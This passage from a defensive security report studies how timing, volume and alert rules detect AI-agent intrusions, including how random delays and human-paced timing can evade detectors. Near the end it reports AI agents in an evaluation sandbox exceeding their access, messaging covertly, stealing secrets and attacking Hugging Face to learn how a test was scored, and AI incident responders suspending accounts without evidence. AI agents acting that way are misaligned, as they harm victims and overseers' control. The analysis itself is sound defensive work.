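| *h* | Detection delay | Time between false alarms, Poisson | Time between false alarms, clustered |
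|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 3 minutes | 11 hours | Under 15 minutes |
| 20 | 7 minutes | 10 weeks | Under 1 hour |
| 30 | 10 minutes | 29 years | Under 2 hours |
| 95 | 32 minutes | Practically never | 1 week |
| 150 | 50 minutes | Practically never | 1 year |

With Poisson counts, a setting that gives a 10-minute detection delay produces almost no false alarms. With clustered counts, the same setting produces more than 12 false alarms a day, and reducing them to one a week triples the delay. A different method wouldn't help much. Polunchenko and colleagues note that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given average time between false alarms, if the observations are independent and the defender knows how they behave before and after the change.

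In practice, defenders don't know this exactly. Polunchenko and colleagues tested CUSUM on a real denial-of-service attack, which they weakened until it raised traffic by only about 2%. They set the threshold to give one false alarm per 1,000 half-second samples on average. CUSUM detected the attack in about 18 seconds, and a related method, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, took about 15. But each also raised three false alarms in the 102 seconds before the attack, compared with the 0.2 or so expected under the model. The model assumed that consecutive samples were independent, which they probably weren't.

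Siris and Papagalou (2004), in *Application of Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Detecting SYN Flooding Attacks*, compared CUSUM with a simpler adaptive threshold. They added artificial floods of connection requests to recorded traffic and counted requests every 10 seconds. The simpler detector raised an alert when the count was at least 50% above its recent average for four intervals in a row. Both methods caught every strong attack within about 30 seconds and raised no false alarms. They also caught every weak attack, which added 50% to normal traffic, though CUSUM's delay rose to about 100 seconds. In the weak-attack tests, 32% of the simpler detector's alarms were false, compared with under 9% of CUSUM's. Both shares would be much higher in ordinary use, because attacks are usually rarer than in the test, which contained about eight in 11 hours.

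More recent methods of change detection also account for the harm done by errors. *Risk-Calibrated Bayesian Streaming Intrusion Detection with SRE-Aligned Decisions* (2025) describes a method that estimates the probability that an incident has begun and alerts when it passes a threshold based on the relative harm of misses and false alarms. On two standard intrusion datasets, the method was more precise than the alternatives at moderate detection rates. Its developers have not yet tested it on live company data.

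### Fast attacks and several windows

A 10-minute delay is too long for some attacks. The intruder that Sysdig recorded copied a database in less than two minutes. For *S* to reach 30 in two minutes, the account would have to average at least 28 events a minute, almost three times its normal rate. The intruder opened eight SSH sessions in that time. If these were the only extra events, they would have added four a minute to the count and raised *S* by only about 2 before the theft ended.

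Defenders therefore run short windows for sudden bursts alongside long ones or CUSUM for small, lasting increases, but each additional test adds false alarms. Suppose a company monitors 20,000 machines, uses four windows and allows each test a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. The last column shows the rate each test would need for the whole company to have 10 false alarms a day, divided equally among the windows:

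| Window | Tests a day for each machine | False alarms a day at 0.1% | Rate needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 seconds | 8,640 | 172,800 | 1 in 69 million |
| 1 minute | 1,440 | 28,800 | 1 in 11.5 million |
| 1 hour | 24 | 480 | 1 in 192,000 |
| 1 day | 1 | 20 | 1 in 8,000 |

The short windows produce nearly all of the false alarms because the detector tests them so often. The average total number of false alarms is the sum of the averages for the individual tests, even when the tests overlap. However, one harmless burst may set off several windows and give the analyst only one thing to investigate.

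A stricter false-alarm rate requires a higher threshold, and the size of the increase depends heavily on clustering. For a machine that averages 10 events a minute, tightening the rate from one in 1,000 to one in 11.5 million raises the one-minute threshold from 21 to 30 if the counts are Poisson, but from 50 to 105 if they are clustered. A month of one-minute counts contains only 43,200 values, so the defender has to estimate the stricter threshold by extrapolating the tail of the distribution, which makes the estimate uncertain.

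Short windows work best for events that are normally rare, such as requests for stored passwords. If a machine makes these requests at random, averaging one every 100 minutes, then four in the same minute are unusual enough to meet the rate of one in 11.5 million, and Sysdig's intruder made 12 in 22 seconds.

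## Disguised timing and legitimate automation

A threshold works only while attackers and legitimate users behave roughly as they did when the defender set it. Attackers can slow their agents or vary their pace until the gaps between requests look more like a person's, and defenders then miss more intrusions. Employees and customers also increasingly use AI agents for ordinary work, which causes more false alarms.

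### Expert doubts about timing

Researchers at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce interviewed 14 practitioners for *Signals in the Noise*, published in June 2026. They asked three of the practitioners, two from cybersecurity and one from AI safety, to assess three kinds of evidence that an AI is acting on its own: its timing, its decisions and its output. The study rates timing lowest because it is easy to disguise.

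One of the three described a long contest over timing. Attackers learned that perfectly regular actions revealed their use of software, so they randomised the gaps between actions. Defenders then tried to recognise the algorithms behind the randomness. Another expected an AI that had escaped control to work during the day and pause overnight. All three thought output was more revealing than timing. For example, an AI might disguise an entire codebase where a person would disguise one function, or use the skills of a state-backed group against a trivial target.

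A software engineer interviewed for another part of the study went further and called it "futile" to try to tell agents from people by their technical traces. Agents increasingly use the same devices, browsers and connections as people, so the engineer recommended monitoring them as if they were human attackers. Other interviewees still thought round-the-clock activity was a useful warning sign.

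The study acknowledges that three experts are a small sample and that a larger one might have produced different opinions. The interviews took place before the Hugging Face intrusion, so none of the three had seen a well-documented attack by a fully autonomous AI. They were also thinking mostly of a capable AI that was trying to hide, which many attackers don't try to do. The intruder that Sysdig recorded hid its address but still made 12 requests in 22 seconds.

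### What imitation costs

Acting at a human pace slows an agent down. If it needs 200 actions that each depend on the one before, it finishes in 10 minutes with 3-second gaps and in 100 minutes with 30-second gaps. The slower pace gives the defender 90 more minutes to notice the intrusion.

An attacker can recover some of that time by running several agents at once, but only for work that can be split up. Many agents can scan different machines together, whereas nobody can use a stolen password before finding it. If a share *s* of the actions has to happen in sequence and *k* agents divide the rest equally, the time needed is:

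time = 100 minutes × [*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *k*]

The table applies this to the 200 actions, with every agent leaving 30-second gaps:

| Agents | Time if no action depends on another | Time if half must happen in sequence | Actions a minute with all agents working |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100 minutes | 100 minutes | 2 |
| 2 | 50 minutes | 75 minutes | 4 |
| 5 | 20 minutes | 60 minutes | 10 |
| 10 | 10 minutes | 55 minutes | 20 |

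Ten agents working in parallel can make up all the time lost to imitating human timing if the actions are independent. If half of the actions must happen in sequence, the attack takes at least 50 minutes, no matter how many agents are used.

Running agents in parallel also raises the volume that slowing them down had reduced. The account in the CUSUM example normally produces 10 events a minute, and an alert is triggered when the running total reaches 30. A single agent with 3-second gaps adds 20 events a minute and triggers an alert in about two minutes. With 30-second gaps, it adds only two a minute, which would rarely trigger one. Ten of these slower agents on the same account add 20 a minute, so the alert comes as quickly as it did with the single fast agent, even though the gaps in each session look human.

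If the agents use different accounts, only a count by target would show the increase. Each session also gets shorter, and ten sessions of 20 actions give a defender much less evidence about each actor than one session of 200.

An automated attacker loses more time by keeping human working hours than by leaving human-length gaps between actions. The intruder at Hugging Face performed 17,613 recorded actions over five days. One agent working around the clock with 30-second gaps could do the same number in just over six days. If it worked only eight hours a day, it would need about 18 working days, or nearly four weeks. An intruder who wants to keep access for months might accept that delay, but a ransomware group would risk discovery before it could demand payment.

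### What human timing looks like on a website

Slowing down doesn't always make an agent look more human, because the gaps in a log depend on what the log records. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, recorded 720 visits to a test shopping site by 12 people, several conventional bots and several AI agents. The medians were:

| | People | Conventional bots | AI agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gap between requests | 0.59 s | 0.40 s | 3.22 s |
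| Time from first to last request | 39 s | 4.4 s | 44 s |

The agents left longer gaps between requests than people, probably because one click by a person often makes the browser send several requests in quick succession. Adding pauses would have made the agents' gaps even less like the human ones. Total visit length distinguished the bots from both agents and people, but hardly distinguished agents from people.

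Xu and Li consider both measures unreliable because they are easy to alter. They also trained four classifiers on 40 features of each visit, including mouse movement, scrolling and the order of actions. All four recognised every human visit in the test, but there were only 24, from four people. Their only mistakes were confusing bots and agents with each other. Adding timing features to the others improved the classifiers' scores by 6 to 8 percentage points, compared with 16 to 24 for features that described how much the visitor did on the page.

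To imitate a website visitor convincingly, a program would therefore have to reproduce much more than pauses. In the study of seven browsing agents and 56 students, Wang and colleagues found that three agents that typed by default left average gaps of about 1 to 10 milliseconds between keystrokes, while the students' gaps were far longer and more variable. Their classifier made almost no errors, but the bot detection offered at the time by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, caught only one of the seven agents. None of these agents was trying to pass for a person, however, and Wang and colleagues warn that future agents may act more like people.

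Cloudflare has since begun to judge behaviour over a whole visit. Its Precursor system, announced in Elmore and Wolters's *Introducing Precursor* (July 2026), runs a script in the visitor's browser. It examines signals such as mouse movements and keyboard timing, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare's Precursor Detects Bots and AI Agents Through Continuous Behavioral Analysis* (2026). Cloudflare's chief technology officer told Verdict that this makes human behaviour "incredibly difficult and expensive" to fake. Cloudflare is describing its own product, but a longer visit does give an imitator more chances to make a mistake. The method needs a web page that can run a script, so it doesn't help a defender watching commands arrive over SSH.

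### Random delays and retrained classifiers

The most detailed test of disguised timing is in *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether a website could identify the language model controlling a visiting agent. The paper treats this as a threat to the agent's user, since a malicious site could choose an attack that works on that model. A defender could use the same method to link sessions or identify an intruder's tools.

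The researchers gave 14 models the same tasks in four environments: two sets of research questions on Wikipedia and two sets of shopping tasks on Amazon. All 14 used the same harness, Midscene.js, which shows the model screenshots and carries out its clicks and keystrokes. A script in each page recorded the agent's actions to the millisecond. From each session the researchers calculated 41 features, including the mean and standard deviation of the gaps between actions, the time before the first action, the depth of scrolling and the spread of clicks across the screen. They then trained several classifiers, of which XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, did best overall.

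The paper scores its classifiers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, which is high only when both are high. Its headline F1 of up to 96% is for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. Averaged over all 14 models, F1 was between 73% and 79%, depending on the environment. Guessing would have scored about 7%, so the models differed consistently, but the classifiers still made many mistakes.

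Timing contributed most to these results. The most influential features included the standard deviation of the gaps, the mean gap between clicks and the time before the first action. These timing patterns might have come from the computers running the models instead of the models themselves, so the researchers ran three of the models on two different serving programs. A classifier trained on timing from one program still scored 80% to 85% on the other. The researchers did not vary the type of processor or its location, either of which could change the gaps.

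The harness mattered much more. The researchers repeated the experiment with six models and a second harness, Browser Use. The table gives the range of average F1 over two environments, where guessing would score about 17%:

| Harness in training | Tested on Midscene.js | Tested on Browser Use |
|---|---:|---:|
| Midscene.js | 81–83% | 10–16% |
| Browser Use | 10–21% | 80–81% |
| Both | 75–81% | 74–78% |

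A classifier trained on one harness was useless on the other, but one trained on both did almost as well as those trained on a single harness. A model's pace can therefore be identified only in combination with the harness it runs in. A defender would need examples of each combination, and attackers can write their own harnesses.

Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays between the agents' actions to test whether this would disguise them. The original classifier's performance fell sharply as the delays grew, but retraining it on sessions with such delays restored most of its performance. The retrained classifier relied more on features that the delays had not changed, such as where the agent clicked, how often it clicked links and how much it used keys such as Enter and Tab. It also used some variation in timing that remained despite the delays.

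They also tried disguising behaviour by instructing four models to follow the same fixed browsing procedure. The original classifier's F1 fell from 92% to 44%. A classifier trained on sessions both with and without the instructions scored 91% on those with them and 89% on those without.

Retraining worked so well partly because the researchers had plenty of labelled sessions with the right kind of disguise, while a defender facing a new intruder normally has none. The result shows that random delays don't erase an agent's habits, but a detector may still fail until the defender has collected examples.

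Other limits make the study weaker evidence about intrusions:

- **Harmless tasks.** The agents looked up facts and filled shopping carts. A classifier trained on one of the two websites scored only 26% to 30% on the other, so there is little reason to expect it to work on an attack.
- **Known models.** The main results assume that the visitor is one of the 14 models. When the researchers left a model out of training and asked whether the classifier could recognise it as unfamiliar, the results ranged from fairly good to worse than guessing.
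- **Known automation.** The researchers assumed that the site had already established that the visitor was an agent, and included no human sessions. The study therefore doesn't show whether delays could make an agent pass for a person.
- **Long sessions.** Average F1 was 27% after 10 recorded events and reached 72% only after 100. Many intrusions leave fewer events than that on any one system.

### Legitimate agents and false alarms

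Timing would become less useful for detecting attackers as legitimate users adopted agents, even if no attacker disguised it. Traffic from such agents is growing quickly from a small base. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to HUMAN Security, a company that sells bot detection, traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year. Crawlers that collect training data still produced 67.5% of all AI-driven traffic, so these agents accounted for less than a third.

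Other widely quoted figures cover all bots. IBM's *The web's top user?* cites Cloudflare data showing that 57.6% of requests in June 2026 came from bots and 42.4% from people. VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* notes that these figures count only requests for web pages and leave out video, games, email and mobile apps. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* describes the shift to a bot majority as agent traffic crossing a historic threshold, but the count includes search crawlers, scrapers and every other kind of bot.

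Harmless bots can also make many unnecessary requests. Galilee, Papper and Galloni report in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that well-behaved bots make billions of requests for pages that haven't changed since their last visit. A high request count from an unfamiliar machine may mean only that its owner didn't set it up to save copies of pages.

None of these figures gives the share of harmless sessions that agents carry out, which determines false alarms. Growth alone isn't enough to calculate that share. If agents made up one in 10,000 of a website's harmless sessions, an 80-fold increase would raise their share to about 0.8%. If they made up one in 1,000, the same increase would raise it to about 7%. The figures also describe public websites, and a company's internal accounts may be quite different.

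The effect on an alert for machine speed is easy to calculate. Suppose, as before, that 95% of malicious sessions are automated and that the defender raises an alert on every automated session on accounts that people normally operate themselves:

| Harmless sessions that are automated | Likelihood ratio | False alerts from 100,000 harmless sessions |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 190 | 500 |
| 1% | 95 | 1,000 |
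| 5% | 19 | 5,000 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 20,000 |

In the earlier example, the costs and base rate made an alert worthwhile only if the likelihood ratio exceeded about 100. Machine speed no longer meets that threshold once about 1% of harmless sessions are automated. More automation among attackers can't make up for this, because 95% of them are already automated.

More precise timing can't raise the ratio, so defenders need another way to recognise harmless agents. One option is Web Bot Auth, in which an agent signs its requests with a cryptographic key that its operator has registered. If 5% of harmless sessions were automated and 90% of those carried a valid signature, only 0.5% of harmless sessions would be both automated and unsigned. If attackers had no valid signatures, the likelihood ratio for unsigned automation would then return to 190.

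That depends on widespread adoption, and Wang and colleagues note that even harmless operators don't sign consistently. A signature also shows only who registered the key. Xu and Li point out that an ordinary script can use an agent's authenticated identity, and that a legitimate agent can do harm if an intruder takes it over. Cloudflare therefore keeps monitoring the bots it has verified and, according to its *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, revokes the verified status of those that abuse its trust.

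### Delays that the defender creates

All of these methods measure the gaps between a visitor's actions, which the visitor can change by pausing. A defender who controls the service can instead delay a reply and watch how the visitor's software responds. Pausing between actions doesn't change how long an agent's harness will wait for a reply.

Pasquini and colleagues use this idea in Shibboleth, a set of decoy services that they described in November 2026. One of them imitates a system for installing software on a group of machines, and its task is to identify the attacker's harness. It measures timing in three ways:

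- **A held request.** The service takes 150 seconds to answer a request that an attacker would expect to finish at once. Some harnesses close the connection when they reach their own time limit. Others leave the command running and let the model continue, so new requests arrive while the first is still open.
- **A slow stream.** The service sends one line of a log every 45 seconds. A harness that stops commands after a period of silence reacts differently from one that limits their total length.
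- **Slow checks.** The service asks the attacker to check several machines and takes a second or two to answer each request. The requests overlap if the harness runs tool calls together, but not if it waits for each one to finish.

The same decoy also collects evidence from text. Its log displays three fake credentials in different formats. Some harnesses hide part of a password or key before the model reads it, each following its own rules about what to hide. If the attacker tries to log in with a shortened credential, the way it was shortened suggests which harness the attacker is using.

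The researchers read the source code of about 20 harnesses to predict how each would behave, and wrote their rules before running the test. Each observation rules out some harnesses until, ideally, one remains. In a test with four harnesses and six models, the rules identified the right harness in 92% of runs. In 44% of runs, the decision came from evidence that the model could not easily have produced itself, and those decisions were always right. Another 47% relied on weaker evidence, such as overlapping requests, which may instead come from a model that wrote a command to send several at once. Three of the six failures were sessions with only four to six requests, too few to identify the harness.

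Pasquini and colleagues don't report how accurate the timing probes would be alone, but the results for individual harnesses give some indication. Two of the four, OpenCode and Claude Code, hide no credentials, so the text evidence can't separate them from each other. The rules still identified OpenCode in 93% of runs and Claude Code in 96%, so request timing must have distinguished them. However, only one model, Claude Opus 5, ran in Claude Code, so some of the timing may reflect the model rather than the harness. For the other two harnesses, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, the hidden credentials may account for much of the accuracy.

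Shibboleth's other main result, identifying which of 15 models is attacking, uses no timing. Two decoys prompt the attacker to name its model as part of an ordinary connection procedure and to write short texts, such as a record of a planned change. The system used the stated name where it seemed valid and the writing style otherwise, and identified the model in 90% to 92% of runs. Writing style alone identified it in only about half. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, accuracy fell from 95% to 8% using stated names, but only from 81% to 77% using writing style.

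Unlike Palisade's honeypot, these decoys don't need the agent to obey hidden instructions. In a comparison across five models, injected requests obtained a model's real name in none of 30 attempts, while the connection procedure obtained it in 14 of 15.

The timing probes rely on a harness's default settings, which an operator can change, and a model can set its own time limit for a command. The 92% figure applies to only four harnesses. All four have many legitimate users, so identifying one doesn't show that a session is malicious. On a real service, unlike a decoy, holding requests open for 150 seconds would mostly inconvenience customers.

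A defender can also combine a timed delay with a question. Xu and Li designed a test for websites that want to admit AI agents but keep out simple scripts. The visitor must read a report of about 820 words and answer a question about it. Eight models answered correctly 96.5% of the time, while two scripts did so 21% and 4% of the time. The models' median times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds.

Xu and Li did not give the test to people, but at 250 words a minute a person would need more than three minutes just to read the report. A correct answer within 10 seconds would therefore be good evidence of a language model, since a simple script would be unlikely to answer correctly and an unaided person would be unlikely to answer that fast. An agent could wait before replying so that its speed didn't distinguish it from a person. It could also answer once and leave the remaining work to a script,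 so a defender would have to repeat the test to find out what was running later in the session.

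## From timing signals to alert rules

A burst of calls or a run of regular check-ins helps a defender only if someone has decided in advance what should happen when it appears. An alert rule records that decision, including the threshold that triggers an alarm and where the alarm goes. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenNMS (2026), which makes network-monitoring software, argued that many organisations already collect the right data but set no threshold on it, or send the alarm to a console that nobody watches.

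### The parts of a rule

A complete rule has seven parts: a condition, a counting key, a window, a threshold, exceptions, a severity and a response. Bousseaden, in *Prioritizing Alerts Triage with Higher-Order Detection Rules*, prints a query from Elastic that contains the first five. It finds computers on which several different security alerts occurred on the same day:

| Part | What it decides | Elastic's query |
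|---|---|---|
| Condition | Which events count | Four types of alert from Elastic's security software |
| Counting key | What the events are counted against | The computer |
| Window | The period of the count | One calendar day |
| Threshold | How many are enough | Two types of alert, three different rules or two different malicious files |
| Exceptions | What to ignore | A harmless file that people use to test antivirus software |

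Defenders set the other two parts, severity and response, outside the query. Severity ranks the alert against others, and the response is what a person or program does about it.

Each part of the rule can let an intruder through. The window here is a fixed calendar day, so the query can miss related alerts that fall on either side of midnight. An exception that covers a whole account creates a permanent blind spot, so it is safer to limit the exception to one program and one action and give it an expiry date.

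Some rules depend on what is new instead of on a count. Another of Elastic's queries runs every 10 minutes, looks back over five or seven days, and reports a type of alert only if it first appeared in the last 10 minutes. The length of the look-back matters because a monthly job would look new every time it ran.

The same event can warrant different severities depending on who causes it. In its release notes, Palo Alto Networks (2025) rates a call from an unusual country as informational for an ordinary cloud identity but medium for a suspicious one. It also rates a first login to Amazon's web console as informational for a user but medium for an identity that doesn't belong to a user, because programs have little reason to use a web page.

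### A rule for a stolen cloud credential

Suppose that a reporting program uses one cloud credential from one data centre. It makes about 30 calls an hour and has never made more than six in a minute. A rule to detect theft of the credential could combine three signs:

- a burst of at least 10 calls in a minute
- a request for a stored password or key that the credential has not requested in the past 90 days
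- a call through a network operator that the credential has not used in the past 90 days

The rule counts calls per credential over any 10-minute window, regardless of the address they come from. It exempts planned deployments, with each exemption limited to one credential and one period. Severity and response depend on how many signs appear together.

Each sign has common harmless causes. A program may retry a failed call many times in a few seconds, a new version may need a new password, and the company may move the program to another provider. But an intruder who steals a credential and uses it from elsewhere to search for more passwords could easily produce all three signs within minutes.

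The intruder in Sysdig's May 2026 case made 12 requests in 22 seconds through Cloudflare. If the stolen credential had never read secrets or used Cloudflare before, all three signs would probably have appeared within half a minute of the first request for an SSH key. That was about three minutes before the intruder logged in with the key.

Log delays could use up those three minutes. Cloud audit logs often arrive several minutes after a call, and Bousseaden warns that rules that combine other alerts add more delay because they run on a schedule. If the logs arrived five minutes late and the rule ran every five minutes, the alert would come five to ten minutes after the burst. The intruder's last database command came five and a half minutes after the first request for a key.

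Suspending the cloud credential would not have been enough either, because the intruder already had the SSH key, which works without the credential. Responders have to replace every secret that the credential was used to read.

### Why combined signals add less than multiplication suggests

Suppose that a company has 10,000 such credentials, and treat each credential on each day as one case. An intruder misuses a credential in one case in 100,000, or about once every 10 days. The signs appear at these illustrative rates:

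| Sign | Malicious cases | Harmless cases | Likelihood ratio | False alerts a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Burst of calls | 60% | 1% | 60 | 100 |
| First-time access to a secret | 50% | 0.5% | 100 | 50 |
| New network origin | 80% | 2% | 40 | 200 |

If an alert required only one of these signs, at most about 1 in 1,000 alerts would be real. If the signs are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 240,000. All three would then appear together in only one harmless case in a million, and about 71% of alerts that required all three would be real.

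Bousseaden relies on this reasoning, writing that each additional independent detection "multiplies the likelihood" that an attack is real. At Elastic, 65 ordinary rules produced nearly 8,000 alerts a day in each production cluster, while the combined rules produced about 30 a day over a 15-day period. This makes the workload far more manageable, but the combined rules' accuracy is unclear because Bousseaden does not say how many of the 30 alerts were real attacks or how many attacks the rules missed.

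The signs are unlikely to be independent in harmless cases. When engineers move a program to a new server, it connects from a new network, reads its passwords for the first time and makes a burst of calls as it starts. Suppose that this happens in one harmless case in 5,000, or twice a day across the company. The results for the combined rule are then very different:

| All three signs together | False alerts | Likelihood ratio | Precision |
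|---|---:|---:|---:|
| If the signs were independent | One every 100 days | 240,000 | 71% |
| With deployments included | Two a day | About 1,200 | 1.2% |
| With exceptions for 95% of deployments | One every nine days | About 22,000 | 18% |

One ordinary activity reduces the likelihood ratio by a factor of 200, even though it causes only a small share of each sign's false alarms. The most useful improvement is therefore to find this shared cause and write an exception for it. A more precise burst threshold would help little, because the program really does make a burst of calls when it starts.

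The rule catches 24% of malicious cases if the signs are independent. But an intruder who searches for secrets may well do it quickly and from a new network, and the rule would catch more cases if these signs tend to occur together.

Defenders can avoid assuming independence by running the combined rule on past records and counting its alerts. Ninety days of records from 10,000 credentials contain 900,000 cases, on which the rule would raise about 180 false alerts without the exceptions and about 10 with them. Either count would be enough to show that multiplication had given the wrong answer.

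Overlapping rules cause a similar problem. One malicious file may trigger both a file rule and a memory rule, producing two alerts that are largely the same evidence. Elastic's query for related processes reduces this risk by requiring at least three different processes and either two types of alert or two different rules. Bousseaden also advises fixing noisy rules before combining them, since their false alarms carry over into every combination that uses them.

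### Matching the response to the confidence

Requiring all three signs would miss about three-quarters of the malicious cases in this example. A graded response uses the weaker combinations too, but does less about them:

| Signs present | Share of malicious cases | False alerts | Response |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Any one | 26% | About 340 a day | Record it for later searches |
| Burst and new origin | 24% | Two a day | Put it in an analyst's queue |
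| First-time secret and one other sign | 22% | Three every two days | Page a person |
| All three | 24% | One every nine days | Suspend the credential and page a person |

The combinations that involve a secret justify a faster response because the intruder can still use the secret after the credential stops working. Only about one in 70 of those alerts would come from a real intrusion, though, so a team might page someone only for credentials that can reach sensitive data and queue the rest.

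At 18% precision, automatic suspension produces about 4.6 wrong suspensions for every right one. A defender should compare it with paging someone, not with doing nothing. If the person on call can respond in 10 minutes, automatic suspension prevents only the harm that the intruder would do in those 10 minutes. It is worthwhile only if that harm is more than about 4.6 times the harm done by a wrong suspension.

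For the reporting program, a wrong suspension may only make a report late. If the credential ran an online shop and a wrong suspension cost $50,000, an automatic suspension would be justified only if the intruder could do about $230,000 of damage in 10 minutes. A milder response is often better, such as blocking requests for secrets but allowing the program's other calls. Automatic suspension also lets anyone who can trigger the rule stop the program.

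AI incident responders have not always judged this trade-off well. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports on OpenSec, a February 2026 study that tested four models on incidents containing text attackers had written to mislead them. GPT-5.2 took containment action in every episode, before it had gathered evidence, and had a false-positive rate of 82.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took containment action in 62.5% of episodes, with a false-positive rate of 45%. All four models identified the real threat when they acted, so the problem was more a lack of restraint than an inability to detect attacks. Newer models may do better, but a company that lets one suspend accounts needs to measure how many legitimate accounts it suspends as well as how many attackers it catches.

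Someone also needs the authority to stop a system outside working hours. The Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem of the Hugging Face intrusion recommends that each AI agent have a named human owner and people authorised in advance to shut it down, according to a summary by one of its co-authors for SANS, a security training organisation.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face shows how much depends on severity and response. Hugging Face detected it when AI triage connected signals from several security systems, including a SIEM (a central system that collects logs and alerts) and tools that watch running programs.

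Correlation was necessary because the individual signals were weak. SANS's summary describes the reconnaissance as low-confidence probes, each below the threshold for escalation. Hugging Face's technical timeline, which *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reproduces at length, describes thousands of faint events across several systems, with the successful path hidden among thousands of failed attempts. In *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, Hatagale counts only 56 actions that took data out, about 0.3% of the total.

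Accounts differ on what then went wrong. noze says the signals were not correlated during the attack. Hatagale says the AI system did connect them into a coherent attack but did not raise the alert's severity, so nobody paged the on-call team. Hugging Face's disclosure supports Hatagale's version, and both accounts agree that the severity stayed too low. Much of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages someone within minutes, "any day of the week".

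Alerting a responder sooner could have made a large difference. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, and its technical report dates their first command on a Hugging Face production server to 16:07 UTC on 11 July. According to noze, the agents gained administrator access to several internal clusters at 22:43. A responder alerted soon after the first command would have had more than six hours to intervene before the agents gained that access.

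OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. It was running them in a sandbox where they could obtain software packages only through an internal server called Artifactory. Its monitoring raised three relevant alerts:

| Date | Signal | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | One system probing many ports | Linked it to a security evaluation and let the run continue |
| 5 July | Artifactory failed after sustained heavy activity | Took the server offline, revoked credentials and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
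| 19 July | Unusual identity-related calls to a programming interface | Began stopping the evaluation five and a half hours later |

Traffic volume triggered the alerts in June and early July, both before the attack on Hugging Face. In June the responders correctly identified the source of the port sweep, but that did not make the activity harmless. The agents were already using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network.

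The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and the first steps to stop the evaluation came at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets and took full control of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI is now developing rules that assign a severity and a required response to particular kinds of behaviour. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will also alert staff to problems within 30 minutes.

### What one action every 22 seconds hides

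The recovered record contains about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. A person could work at that pace but could not sustain it for four and a half days without sleep.

The average conceals large differences between days:

| Day | Recovered actions | Average time between actions |
|---|---:|---:|
| 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 21 seconds |
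| 10 July | 1,135 | 76 seconds |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 11 seconds |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22 seconds |
| 13 July, until 14:14 | 1,130 | 45 seconds |

It also combines the work of many agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the incident at OpenAI's offices and found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted the test's solutions, but the investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

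If 700 agents had shared the recovered actions equally, each would have performed about 25, or one every 4.3 hours. Like the 22-second average, this figure doesn't give the pace of any one agent, because agents joined and left at different times and some did far more than others.

The record is also incomplete because it comes largely from one outside sandbox. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face reported "tens of thousands" of automated actions. If the true number was 35,000, the average gap between actions would be 11 seconds. The agents also sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in a little over five days, roughly one every six or seven seconds. OpenAI could have counted those, but Hugging Face could not.

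Hugging Face's monitoring also could not have recorded all of the recovered actions. The agents first read data from its production servers early on 11 July, after taking at least 4,900 of those actions. Most of the earlier work took place on other organisations' systems.

All this makes a simple rate threshold unreliable. The agents averaged one action every 22 seconds, or 2.7 a minute. In the earlier CUSUM example, an account normally made 10 events a minute and the running total rose only when the rate exceeded 13. Adding all the agents' actions to that account would raise its average rate to 12.7, so an alert would be unlikely. At the pace of 11 July, the rate would be 15.3 and an alert would take about 13 minutes. But the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, and spreading that day's actions equally across them would add only about one event every eight minutes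 to each server. A single action can produce many log entries, so the real counts could have been higher.

Regular check-ins were a stronger pattern in theory. A control script on the compromised servers fetched new commands every five seconds, or 17,280 times a day per server. However, the commands came from a public dataset on Hugging Face's own platform, so a filter for rare destinations would have ignored the traffic.

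Counting by identity might have worked better. With one stolen credential, the agents listed about 54 destinations and, by Hatagale's account, gained administrator access to two clusters within one second. But the credential belonged to a connector shared by several clusters, so it may have routinely contacted many of them. Its use from an unfamiliar server would have been more informative, and a rule could have combined that signal with the count.

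New devices on the company's private network are another possible signal, but the sources disagree about how many there were. OpenNMS and Hatagale write that the agents enrolled a device 181 times, while noze says that they reached 181 devices that were already enrolled. A count of new devices would have revealed a lot if the agents made those enrollments, but very little if the devices were already there.

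Defenders can use the published timeline to test such rules. Hatagale suggests replaying the intrusion and recording which action first triggers an alert, then checking whether the same rule also fires during an ordinary day's processing. Elastic has matched each stage to its existing detection rules, which detect particular behaviour, such as theft of cloud credentials, rather than an unusual pace.

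### How four AI-driven operations came to light

The published accounts do not credit timing alone with revealing any of the best-documented AI-driven operations:

| Operation | Who found it | What revealed it | What timing or volume added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | The victim | Correlated alerts from several systems | Possibly some of the weak signals |
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | Anthropic, the model provider | Misuse of Claude | Evidence that AI did most of the work |
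| Sysdig's case, May 2026 | Sysdig's researchers | Activity after a break-in through an exposed notebook | Support for one step in attributing it to an agent |
| Unit 42's case, May 2026 | Unit 42's researchers | A file server that the attacker's agent exposed | Nothing |

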